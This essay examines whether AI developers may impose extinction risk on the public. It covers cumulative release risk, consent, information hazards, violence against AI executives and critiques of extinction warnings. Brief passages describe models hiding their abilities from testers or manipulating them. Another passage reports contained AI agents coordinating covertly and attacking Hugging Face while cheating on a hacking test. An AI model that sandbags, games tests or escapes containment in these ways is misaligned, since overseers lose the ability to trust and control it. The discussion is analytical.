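Häggström calls the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk of extinction "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He thinks the figure deserves very serious weight, but he will not call the risk forbidden on that basis alone. The calculation multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, as Pascal did when he argued that even a small chance of heaven should make people bet on God. Decision theorists still disagree about whether such calculations are sound. If this one also counts Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future people, the same risk gives 10 billion expected deaths, more than the number of people now alive.

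The sum may also understate the problem. Counting expected deaths treats a certain loss of 8,000 people and a one-in-a-million chance of losing everybody as equally bad, but many people would find the second worse because nobody would be left to recover. The encyclopedia criticizes the method for ruling out this kind of caution about large disasters.

Pascal's problem, in which a tiny chance of an enormous harm dominates a decision, matters less as the probability grows. Bengio cites a survey published in December 2023 in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm, and he says 5% is far too high to raise that problem. Even a 2% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

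That 2% comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he defines his "Faust parameter" as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions, and says it "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström treats the number as a threshold below which AI development need not stop, and adds Aaronson's argument that AI might save people from other dangers. Some readers mistook the 2% for an estimate of the actual risk. Aaronson then gave about 2% for that as well, as the chance that the AI race plays a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely that the race would help to save humanity.

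A Faust parameter is the highest risk of catastrophe that one person would accept. An AI developer with a parameter of 2% is staking other people's lives as well as their own, and some of those people may not accept any risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticizes AI technologists for setting such risk tolerances themselves, without democratic deliberation. For contrast, it quotes a proposed design target of about one-hundredth of the minimal risk that everyone already faces from natural hazards.

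### Why a tolerable risk adds up

Häggström's own objection to the Faust parameter is that the risk accumulates with each release. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release independently has a 2% chance of ending the world, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

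| Number of releases | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% |
| 34 | 49.7% |
| 35 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 86.7% |

If each release carried a 2% risk of extinction, extinction would become more likely than survival by the thirty-fifth. Keeping the total risk to 2% over 35 releases would require a risk of about 0.06% per release, or one in 1,700.

Independence is a strong assumption. The 2% might instead reflect doubt about a single fact, such as whether systems built by present methods turn against people at all. If the first release settled that question, later releases would add no risk, and the total would stay at 2%. Real releases probably fall somewhere between these two cases. The calculation could also understate the risk, since each model is more capable than the last and the safety of GPT-5 is weak evidence for the safety of GPT-9. Either way, people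 who hear about one release at a time cannot judge the total risk they are being asked to accept, so an honest warning has to cover the whole series.

Häggström does not publish an exact value for his own parameter, but he puts it far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages. He says others can dispute that judgement, but developers should have to show convincingly, before release, that the risk is small. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) also places the burden of proof on developers, and says explicitly that this does not amount to a ban.

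Häggström argues that the companies' safety tests cannot provide the evidence he wants. No finite set of tests covers everything a model may meet in use. A clever enough model could hide its abilities from the testers. The testers also have to use the model before they know it is safe, so a model that is good at manipulating people could manipulate the testers during the test. If he is right, nobody can meet the burden with present methods, and asking developers to meet it means, in practice, asking them to stop.

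### The Trinity test

Häggström knows of one earlier case in which a few people risked every life on the planet. Before the Manhattan Project's first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, some uncertainty remained about whether the blast might start a chain reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. The physicists' consensus was that it probably would not, and three of them studied the problem more closely. Nobody asked the rest of the world, and doing so in wartime would have revealed the bomb.

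The report by the three physicists ends by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI released the model while reporting that it was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, and that "further research is needed".

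The dates weaken the parallel. Häggström writes that the Trinity test went ahead despite the report's inconclusive ending, but his own reference list dates the report to 1946, a year after the test. The physicists may have done the calculations before the test. Their main result was also firmer than the report's last sentence suggests. According to a summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, heated air always loses more energy to radiation than the reactions release, so the fire would go out.

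Hans Bethe, a physicist who had spent three years on the bomb, later told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", Time reported. He was more certain in a 1991 interview, quoted by a Physics Forums user called undefined314, where he remembered the calculations as showing that it was "incredibly impossible".

The Trinity physicists could calculate a safety margin because they understood roughly how nuclei and radiation behave. Nobody can calculate an equivalent margin for superintelligence, which makes the AI case worse than the nuclear one. Trinity is therefore a better example of a small group deciding for everyone that a risk was small enough, with no outsiders able to check, than of people ignoring an unsolved danger. Some people would have refused even a small risk. Inside Science quotes the view that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to "run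 the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind".

### Consent without a veto

Requiring Altman to get informed consent from everyone whose life he risks would give each of them a veto, and Häggström concedes that a veto for everyone would block nearly every large project. This objection comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argued in 2006 against extending informed consent beyond medicine. If everyone affected by a dam or a railway could refuse it, the technological progress that made people richer would have stopped long ago. Hansson says it is wrong to call an arrangement informed consent when the people affected cannot refuse.

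Hansson also objected that a builder often cannot say exactly who will be affected. That problem does not arise with extinction, which would affect everyone. His most important objection was that consent only lets people accept or reject a ready-made proposal, when they might want to help draw up the alternatives. This objection applies fully to AI, and it is one reason some people care more about citizens' assemblies and votes than about warnings.

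But none of this removes the duty to inform. Informed consent involves both knowing about a risk and being able to refuse it, and only the power to refuse stops projects. A town can tell residents about a planned chemical plant without giving each of them a veto, and they still have good reason to complain if the council hides the plans.

Häggström wants collective consent, which would require an electorate that understands AI risk and democratic elections with that risk at the centre of the campaigns. In August 2025 he saw neither. He adds that the companies would need this consent even if they avoided catastrophe, because their success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society.

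An election is an imprecise way to get the public's consent. Voters choose between candidates who also have views on taxes and abortion, so a winner can seldom say that people voted for AGI. A majority would also be accepting a risk of death on behalf of a minority that voted against it, although democracies already do this when they go to war. Asking people for comments would not be enough. Lazar and Pascal write that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", since the company that invites the comments still decides which questions are open.

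A one-time vote also gives people no way to withdraw their consent later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), which proposes a way for users to report problems with AI systems after release, holds that democratic legitimacy depends partly on people's ability to revoke their consent. Because extinction is irreversible, consent is meaningful here only if voters can withdraw it while development can still be stopped, and to do that they need to hear about new dangers as they arise.

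### Consent across borders

Suppose the United States holds the election Häggström wants. Americans debate AI risk for a year, understand it well, and vote to go ahead. They make up about 4% of the world's population. The Kenyan farmer had no vote, so from her position the Americans have joined Altman in deciding what risk she will bear.

A world referendum would include her, but no institution has the authority to hold one. Governments could instead agree on her behalf through a treaty. Bengio thinks that protecting against catastrophic misuse and loss of control will require every country to take part in the longer term. He expects governments in the Global South to sign only if the treaty stops AI from becoming a tool of domination and shares its benefits globally. Such a treaty would come much closer to the fair exchange of risks that drivers have. But many governments do not represent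 their people, and when a dictator signs, his subjects have not consented. Governments also lack expertise, and the UN panel found that most cannot assess the most capable models.

Collective consent may be the right standard for a country, but no existing procedure secures it for the whole world. Warning people in other countries is much easier than getting their consent. A farmer abroad who can't vote in US elections can still learn what people developing AI in California think they might do to her, and press her own government to object.

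### Does using a chatbot count as consent?

The Vox journalist Sigal Samuel calls it very misleading to claim that user numbers prove the public already consents to what AI companies do. Some people base this claim on figures such as the 100 million active users ChatGPT had two months after its launch.

Samuel says that consent usually means informed consent, and that much of the public does not know the downsides of these systems. For example, AI uses so much energy that Google and Microsoft have been reneging on their climate pledges. People also use technology under pressure, and she says she would not be on X if it were not important for a journalist's job. Even someone who freely accepts a chatbot has not accepted the larger project of building AGI. Samuel is enthusiastic about narrow AI, meaning systems built for a single task such as translation. She says that plenty of people want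 it too, while polls show that most Americans do not want AGI.

The distinction between the two is less clear than this, because a chatbot is already a general-purpose product and its subscribers help pay for the next model. Her point about ignorance has also been somewhat weaker since September 2026, because many users have now seen the warnings and kept using chatbots.

A better reply starts from Hansson's concession that informed consent can apply between a company and its individual customers. Marta, the school secretary in Ohio, can accept the risk that a chatbot gives her bad advice about a letter to parents, but she cannot accept a risk of death on behalf of the caretaker, who has never used it. She also cannot protect herself by refusing. A passenger who gets out of the taxi is safe from the jump, but deleting the app would leave Marta in just as much danger from superintelligence.

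### What Amodei said producers owe

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI developer Anthropic, has accepted a duty to tell the public about the risks, at least for jobs. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He said the technology's producers have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming", and that AI companies and the government should stop "sugar-coating" it.

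He also said, "Most of them are unaware that this is about to happen." News outlets disagree about whom he meant. The Daily Beast's *Tech Billionaire Dario Amodei Warns About Looming Jobs Apocalypse* applies the quotation to most Americans. Morris (2025), in *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*, puts it after a sentence about warning the public and the government, and uses an ellipsis to join it to the remark about duty, which comes several paragraphs later in the original. The original sentence just before "most of them" is about workers who will not realise that their jobs are at risk until it is too late. He seems to have meant workers, though lawmakers and chief executives appear a line or two earlier and the interviewers chose the order of his remarks. He was not talking about extinction, whichever group he meant.

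The duty to warn people that they may lose their jobs surely extends to warning them that they may lose their lives. Amodei could answer that he was much more confident about jobs, but lower confidence is a reason to state the uncertainty along with the warning, as he did when he gave a 25% chance of things going really badly.

Altman has made the same point from the public's side. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes him on a plan to let people elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he were not involved, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" The article also criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for never asking the public whether it wanted their chatbots.

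### Warning people and building it anyway

Amodei spent the day of the Axios interview on stage, promoting a model that could code at near-human levels. He acknowledged the contradiction between promoting AI and warning about it, calling it "a very strange set of dynamics", but said that a warning alone would leave workers a little better off if the company managed to get it to them. That is fair for jobs, because a junior paralegal who hears the warning in time can choose another career.

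Drug companies warn people about side effects and go on selling the drug, and few people object. The warning is enough because patients can refuse the drug. A warning about extinction from AI is not enough, because the public cannot opt out of the risk. A developer who gives one has been honest with people, which is part of what respect demands. But unless they can use the warning to stop the developer, it does little for their safety, and the developer has not obtained their consent.

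The usual defence of building dangerous AI is that somebody else would build it anyway. Häggström takes this seriously as an explanation of the companies' behaviour. He rules out ignorance, since Altman and Amodei have both spoken about the danger for years. He also suggests that each company thinks humanity needs it to get there first, that staff are overconfident about solving alignment in time, and that the market rewards speed. But he insists that "an explanation for a behavior is not automatically an excuse for it", and compares the companies with people who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Tegmark makes the same complaint in Value the Markets' *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI*, where he says that the four big AI chief executives all describe the technology as "so dangerous and so scary" that they alone must build it.

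The defence has some force, because if one careful lab closes while its rivals carry on, the public is no safer and loses a source of warnings from people who see the newest models. But a developer who relies on this defence should want somebody to stop all the labs at once, including its own. In 2025 Amodei still said that nobody could step in front of the train, only steer it. By September 2026 he wanted to slow AI development, and his company was asking for a law that would allow unsafe models to be blocked. Such a law would give people outside the companies the power to refuse unsafe models, which a warning cannot do.

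## The case that public warnings can do more harm than good

Some of the people who took the danger most seriously were reluctant to tell the public about it. A warning cannot by itself stop a developer, and they feared it might do harm by drawing in more developers, producing foolish laws or frightening people who could not act on it. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum essay written after Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed its users, describes its author's earlier hope that experts could settle the matter without the public. People who held this view could accept that everyone has a right to know and still think that using that right carelessly might get everyone killed.

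### When true information does harm

The vocabulary for this worry comes from Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. The paper catalogues these hazards but does not estimate how common the harms are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. Its categories therefore show how a warning could backfire, but they don't establish that it will.

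Someone who thinks AI cannot threaten human survival objects instead that the warnings are false. But it is true that Hubinger holds the estimate he gave, whether or not the estimate is right, so reports of what experts believe can be information hazards too.

Bostrom conceded that even studying existential risks might do more harm than good, but he hoped that on balance it reduced the risks, and he published *Superintelligence* three years later.

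### Starting a race

Bostrom uses the term "idea hazard" for a general idea that creates a risk even without technical detail. For example, showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that somebody else will build one. An attention hazard arises when people dwell on a dangerous possibility that is already public. An adversary with countless ways to do harm can shorten his search by noticing which one the experts fear. For instance, a general who hears that AI may soon be able to defeat all of humanity may think that it could also defeat his enemies.

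A warning can speed up the race in this way only if some government or firm with enough money has not yet grasped what AGI would be worth. The warning, rather than the technology itself, must persuade it, and it must then respond to the danger by building AGI.

In a forum debate soon after ChatGPT came out, one participant thought that most governments still knew little about AGI. The largest training runs probably cost no more than $200 million, while even France could spend $50 billion and bring AGI much closer. The participant expected governments that heard about the danger to try to build a safe AGI before China built an unsafe one. Misuse by bad people is easier to understand than loss of control, and the obvious response to it is for good people to get AGI first. A government that did understand loss of control might still race because it overrated its own competence.

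The Manhattan Project followed this pattern. Bostrom recalls that many of its scientists joined because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, which was reasonable at the time but turned out to be unfounded. The physicist Richard Feynman later thought he had been right to join, but wrong not to reconsider once it was clear Germany had no bomb. However, the warning that helped to start the project was a private letter to President Roosevelt, signed by Albert Einstein, rather than a public campaign.

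The AI race also began without a public warning. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who doubted that language models were really intelligent, became more worried when rapid releases by OpenAI and Microsoft pushed Google to rush out its own. President Trump dismissed the warnings when he refused to slow down in September 2026, so it is unlikely that he was racing because he believed them.

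Fear of AI may still have contributed to the race to build it, but through a few rich and well-informed people. Musk, who had recommended *Superintelligence*, helped found OpenAI in 2015. Not warning the general public would not have stopped him from reading the book.

### Simple stories and bad laws

Because AI risk is a hard subject, voters may hear an account so simplified that they demand the wrong policy. Bostrom uses the term "ideological hazard" for cases where true information misleads people because it combines with false beliefs or gaps in their knowledge. He imagines Bob, who obeys everything in his scripture but has not noticed its command to drink sea water. If someone told Bob about it, he would drink the water and become ill.

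The equivalent for AI is a voter who learns that it could kill everyone, but not how, and then supports anything called AI safety. Cautious forum members pointed to climate change, where many worried people concentrate on recycling, avoiding plastic and eating organic food. A lab could exploit this by backing a safety law that left the real danger untouched while the public assumed the problem was solved. People might also turn against AI as a whole and block harmless medical or scientific uses.

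This could happen. But a critic who claims that warnings make policy worse also has to show that a better policy would have passed without them, which is doubtful. According to a 2022 forum proposal for careful public outreach, researchers were unsure which policies would help, and companies with billions at stake could defeat most serious proposals if voters did not care. The proposal's remedy for bad laws was a board of safety experts who would rate policies publicly. Bostrom similarly argues that when an ideological hazard comes from partial information, the best response may be to provide more information.

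### Splitting along party lines

Warnings about climate change became a partisan matter in the United States, and warnings about AI could too. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* cites 2013 work by the political scientist Deborah Lynn Guber as evidence that half the public grew more sceptical of human-caused warming even as the evidence for it strengthened. The essay suggests that people reason towards beliefs their friends will approve of. It also says that the causes are unclear, and that facts probably don't usually strengthen the beliefs they contradict.

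The same thing would happen with AI only if party leaders took opposite sides and their voters followed them. Warnings would then do more harm than silence only if the split blocked something that quiet persuasion could have achieved. The danger is probably greatest where two parties alternate in power. The 2022 proposal suggested that campaigners might start in countries such as the Netherlands or Germany, where opposing whatever the other side supports is a less useful strategy.

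In September 2026, both Republicans and Democrats in Congress were alarmed about AI. But Trump and the Republican Speaker rejected calls for a slowdown, which gave Republican voters a party position to follow. Two weeks of unusual agreement is too little evidence to rule out AI becoming a partisan issue, as climate change did.

Delay is also risky, because other people will talk about AI in the meantime. The forum essay observed that most people's beliefs about extinction from AI were weak and did not yet follow party lines, and it argued for persuading people before those beliefs hardened. Helping someone form an opinion is easier than changing it after her party has taken a position. The fear of polarisation can therefore be a reason to speak early, if the speakers do not all belong to one camp.

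### Forecasts that seem to fail

Experts who warn of a catastrophe may lose the public's trust if the catastrophe does not come. How much trust they ought to lose depends on what they said. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that Hubinger's 10% is right and that there is no risk at all. If ten years pass safely, her confidence in his figure should fall only slightly:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1) = 47%

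Survival was likely on either view, so she learns little from it. If he had said 99%, the same safe decade should reduce her confidence from 50% to about 1%.

Most people do not do this calculation. A headline writer may leave out the 10%, and in 2036 readers may remember only that a man at Anthropic said everyone would die. Coxon's reference to the end of the decade gives them an even earlier date to check. Forecasters of extinction are also at a disadvantage because nobody would survive to confirm a correct forecast.

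The forum essay argues that overstated certainty is especially damaging. It grants that Yudkowsky might be rational to call doom 99% certain under certain assumptions, but argues that a busy listener will decide he is crazy without waiting to hear them. The damage can extend to people who never made the claim. Bostrom describes a signaling hazard in fields that attract cranks, where able academics stay away to protect their reputations and important work goes undone.

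Experts can also lose credibility by saying nothing. Many people were shocked in September 2026 to learn how long insiders had been discussing extinction. People who learn that researchers kept quiet for the public's own good have reason to doubt later reassurances. Bostrom thinks outsiders are often right to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy, and notes that clumsy attempts to suppress a text attract readers to it. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

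He suggests that the best argument for near-total openness may itself rest on an information hazard. Honest reporting depends on people expecting it from one another, and each convenient exception weakens that expectation. A researcher who understates her fears to avoid a panic may succeed, but she also makes her colleagues harder to believe when they say a model is safe.

### Distress without power

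Bostrom's clearest example of a harmful truth is a dying mother whose only son has been killed in a distant war. If the letter reporting his death reaches her in time, she spends her last days in despair instead of dying in peace. He calls this a disappointment hazard, and it is most serious when the person might otherwise never have found out. Sudden extinction would be such a case, because someone who had never heard of the danger would have enjoyed her life until the end.

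arisAlexis (2025), in *To know or not to know*, weighed this kind of distress against the practical benefits of knowing that AGI is coming. The essay, posted on LessWrong, assumes for the sake of argument that ordinary people cannot change the outcome. They can still change their own lives. They might take the big trip now, tell someone they love them, or buy shares in the companies that will own the digital workforce. They might look after their health in the hope of surviving until medicine can stop ageing. They would also have time to prepare themselves mentally, as the Stoics did, and would be less likely to stand and stare like the inhabitants of Pompeii.

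However, arisAlexis argues that warning the public could cause uncontrolled anxiety and social revolt. People who learn that a few companies are transforming the world against their will might riot, call for war or elect "crazies" who make everything worse. For arisAlexis, whether to tell people depends on timing. Everyone should know if the change is coming tomorrow, but perhaps not if it is fifty years away. arisAlexis expected it within about ten years and felt obliged to spread the word, but was not fully certain that this was right.

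Some of the advice is risky. Healthy habits are worthwhile even if AGI never arrives, as the essay points out, but a person who stops working towards a pension could end up poor in old age. The essay also largely avoids the hardest case. When a commenter complained that it ignored extinction, arisAlexis replied that knowing you might die had no value if nothing could be done about it, except perhaps a worldwide revolt against the labs.

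That answer depends on people being powerless, but they are powerless partly because they don't know about the risks. One frightened voter can do almost nothing, but several million can change what a senator supports. The dying mother's case is different because she cannot bring her son back, however many other mothers read the letter. Bostrom notes that even she might want to change her will. Some philosophers also think it is bad for a person not to know what matters most to her, however happy she is.

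Withholding information about a danger from adults to protect their peace of mind is also paternalistic, because it overrides their choices for their own good. This objection is strong against a developer that conceals what it knows and weaker against someone who declines to run a mass campaign. A patient can ask her doctor not to tell her the prognosis, but people could not choose whether Coxon's post appeared on their screens. People who want the information should be able to find it, but not every frightening estimate has to be pushed at people who would rather not see it.

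### Attacks and threats

A warning can also lead a listener to violence. A person who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may see attacking them as self-defense. If even one in ten million listeners reacted this way, an audience of 50 million would produce five attackers.

The authorities say that a 20-year-old Texan threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, setting fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police found a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. About two years earlier, he had joined the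 online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and that none of his 34 forum messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had flagged one as ambiguous. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both condemned violence.

He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. At a hearing on 8 July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). If that is correct, it is hard to say how much the warnings contributed. Without them, he might have attacked somebody else for another reason, or the talk of extinction might have led him to choose this target while he was ill.

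Other incidents had different or unclear motives. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a Wall Street Journal article by Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), describes a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby five days after the attack on Altman's house. He told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The episode ended without violence or an arrest. That month another man allegedly threatened to skin the children of Anthropic employees as punishment for something he said had been stolen.

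Several of the remaining cases involve data centres. The National (2026) reports that a city councillor in Indianapolis linked shots fired at his home to his support for a data centre. The Justice Department said opposition to AI data centres was among the motives for a foiled plot against a martial arts event at the White House in June. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, found that most violent rhetoric about data centres threatened the facilities themselves, and that activists often ran vitriolic campaigns against local officials. These officials have no bodyguards, and the Center cites a prediction that attackers will target them as executives improve their own security.

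Much of this anger comes from more immediate concerns than extinction. The Soufan Center (2025) found that opponents of data centres commonly called for destroying the centres before they destroyed livelihoods. SOFX, a security news site, attributes much of the resistance to electricity prices, water use and noise. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported polls in which most Americans were pessimistic about AI, generally because of immediate worries such as automation at work or damage to human relationships.

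The attack on Altman's house is therefore the only case here with an alleged link to fear of extinction, and nobody has shown that public warnings caused it. All these incidents happened before the September posts, so they are not evidence of what a warning to a mass audience does. The National notes that violence against technology is older than these incidents, citing Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombings began in about 1978.

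The danger still gives people who warn the public a reason to choose their words carefully. They can add that killing an executive would not serve the attacker's purpose, because the company would replace him and its rivals would keep building. After the attack, Altman said that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked for calmer rhetoric.

### Scientists and officials first

Many cautious people wanted to start with a smaller audience. The participant who worried about France advised an author to write his planned book for scientists instead of the general public. The argument was that most people still have a poor idea of which remedies for climate change work, even though it is easier to explain than AI risk. AI researchers also care more about their peers' respect than about public opinion, so changing the profession's views might change what its members were willing to build.

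Officials were the other natural audience, especially for technical rules that few voters would read. The 2022 proposal also suggested approaching neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, who could speak with authority and did not build AI for a living. The forum essay argued that experts were the most important people to convince, because the public follows experts it trusts.

The experience described in the essay was less encouraging. Ordinary people were surprisingly easy to persuade, but specialists in machine learning and cognitive science often dismissed the argument as ridiculous. The essay suggests that some may have been defending their field. It also describes a calmer talk with a friend who had worked at DeepMind, where the main disagreement was about timing. The friend thought dangerous AI was about thirty years away, if it came at all, and saw no point in working on the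 problem yet.

The plan could succeed only if experts and officials would act without pressure from voters, and if the message stayed within the group. The planned book's author doubted the second condition, since journalists read scientific papers and simplify or distort them in retelling. The first condition also looks doubtful, because the people who were told first often had the most to gain from carrying on. The lab heads who signed the 2023 statement went on building more powerful systems, and the ministers who met at Bletchley Park did not stop them.

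Things might have gone worse if the campaigners had started with the public in 2014, when they had no working chatbots to point to and few famous scientists on their side. The 2023 statement gave later warnings some authority. Telling experts first can be a sensible way to prepare for telling everyone else, but it becomes hard to defend if the public is never told.

### What survives September 2026

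After a post about extinction drew a hundred million views, nobody could keep the subject among specialists. Further discussion can still do harm because, as Bostrom argues, repeating public information makes it more prominent. But the argument that warnings could start a race to build AGI is now much weaker, since any government that could afford to build it has already heard how powerful AI developers expect it to be.

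Distress, lost credibility and party conflict depend much more on how people give warnings. Bostrom uses the term "evocation hazard" for the risk that a vivid description will trigger harmful mental processes that dry prose would not. For some other hazards, he suggests choosing the format and context of the information carefully, and that seems right here too. But dry statements are easy to ignore, and Coxon's blunt post probably reached far more people than the sober statement of 2023.

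The forum essay recommends honesty, humility and respect for listeners, who should have time to think. For Marta, the school secretary, that might mean telling her how widely the experts' estimates differ, and that she can call her senator about a bill Congress is considering. She would probably still be worried, but she would know roughly how worried the experts were and what she could do next.

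## The case that extinction warnings overstate what experts know

Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. A reader could easily take this to mean that experts know AI is likely to kill everyone, which is a much more doubtful claim. Some critics object to extinction warnings for this reason. They can agree that people have a right to be told about risks, but they hold that the information must be accurate, and that presenting a contested guess as expert knowledge does not satisfy that right.

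An honest report of a belief can still mislead. Suppose two of a hospital's ten doctors think a patient's mole has a 10% chance of killing her, and the other eight think it is harmless. If a nurse tells her that doctors at the hospital believe the mole could kill her, the statement is true, but she will overestimate how many doctors agree and how sure they are.

### Rogue AI and rogue humans

The philosopher Seth Lazar and two co-authors replied to the one-sentence statement on extinction on the day it came out in May 2023, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). They accepted that recent advances might have made it more likely that an AI would one day wipe out humanity, but they thought a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the same harm much sooner. In their view, the greatest dangers of past technologies came from people who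 used them to gather wealth and power, and the industry leaders who had signed the statement were in the best position to do this with AI. They thought the rules those leaders proposed against future rogue AI would strengthen that position further, and they warned against people who want to profit from creating a danger and also be trusted to protect others from it.

The essay also argued that if the signers believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies among them should shut down their data centres at once. If they thought runaway AI was a long way off, as the essay supposed most of them did, they should put inequality and the loss of freedom first, because AI was already making both worse. Scientific American reported a similar criticism, that speculative scenarios distract people from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

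The dilemma looks different now that the danger no longer seems remote to the people issuing the warnings. By September 2026, Hubinger was giving odds for the next decade, and Amodei was worried about the next six to twelve months. But they have not shut down their data centres, so the lab leaders can still be accused of inconsistency. The public can learn little from that inconsistency about how large the danger is.

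Experts do worry a great deal about what people will do with AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who were asked to pick the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the centralisation of power, picked by 23.5%. If the experts had spread their choices evenly, 12.5% would have picked each risk, so the leading risk was picked only about twice as often as that. The survey question also left out anything the experts expected to happen after 2030.

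People who take extinction seriously often share the concern about human power. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey about where their field should put more resources. Forty-three wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents overall leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into the risk of takeover by a misaligned AI. Because the survey asked about extra resources, some may simply have thought that this risk already got enough. Even so, specialists evidently can worry about both risks. Researchers have tested in experiments whether the public can too.

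### Forecasts from inside the labs

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks working at a frontier lab distorts people's forecasts. He and his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic often find the staff there out of touch, especially at Anthropic, and he writes that they operate with "a religious energy". Someone who spends every day among people who expect superintelligence soon may forget that this is a prediction.

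Lambert credits many of the insiders with betting on AI early and being right repeatedly, but he argues that this does not make their next forecast right. That forecast depends on recursive self-improvement making progress so fast that nobody can monitor the systems. He instead expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI tools help researchers but each round of improvement brings less than the insiders expect. This is because the models are far better at mathematics and programming than at intuition and creativity, and people still have to build the models and decide how to use a company's resources. He wrote in September 2026 that he had not yet seen efficiency gains build on one another in the way such rapid progress would require. This disagreement is more useful than one about p(doom) because later evidence could prove him wrong.

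His evidence about lab culture is his own impressions and those of his friends. The forecasts could also be right even if the culture distorts them, because people who work with the newest models have seen things that outsiders have not. One test is whether people outside the labs agree. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of human extinction at about 50%. But people who leave a lab may keep its assumptions, so researchers who have never worked at one would be a better test.

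Lambert also has something at stake, because he supports open models, which anyone can download, and fears that governments would restrict them after a bad incident. He saw some good news in incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were roughly doing what people had told them to do. One of his readers replied that the attack had already shown a loss of control without any self-improvement, and that obedience is not enough because people sometimes give mistaken or malicious instructions.

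Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, also thinks that nobody knows where self-improvement would lead. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he argues that people lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. If he is right, neither confident forecasts of extinction nor confident reassurances have much support.

### Warnings without evidence

Several journalists complained that Coxon had offered no proof. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wanted emails, screenshots or examples of leaders who had ignored warning signs. She quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected "terrible policy" to result. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said that Coxon had revealed nothing about either company's practices that was not already public, and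 so was not blowing the whistle on them.

The complaint is fair about the companies' conduct, since Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and readers could reasonably ask what he had seen there. It is less fair about extinction. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so nobody can prove that it will kill people, and the most anyone can offer is an argument and some evidence from weaker systems. Forlini also thought the post's lack of detail might make it easier for other researchers to speak up, since they would not feel that they had to prove everything first.

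Specific evidence about loss of control was available elsewhere. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) summarises the investigation. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 AI agents separate, but they found a way to communicate, and 700 of them took part in the attack. On one message board they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. The agents were trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill. Techdirt objects to calling this "rogue" because it considers the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues.

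The investigation is good evidence that a leading lab failed to contain its own systems. It is much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone, since cheating on a test is very different from killing people. But a warning that mentioned the investigation would have given regulators something to act on, because they can require better containment. They can do little with only the claim that AI might kill us all.

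### Fear as advertising

A company that warns its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors. This is why many readers took Hubinger's post for a sales pitch. In their 2023 essay, Lazar and colleagues made the related charge that alarm helps industry leaders shape the rules in their own favour.

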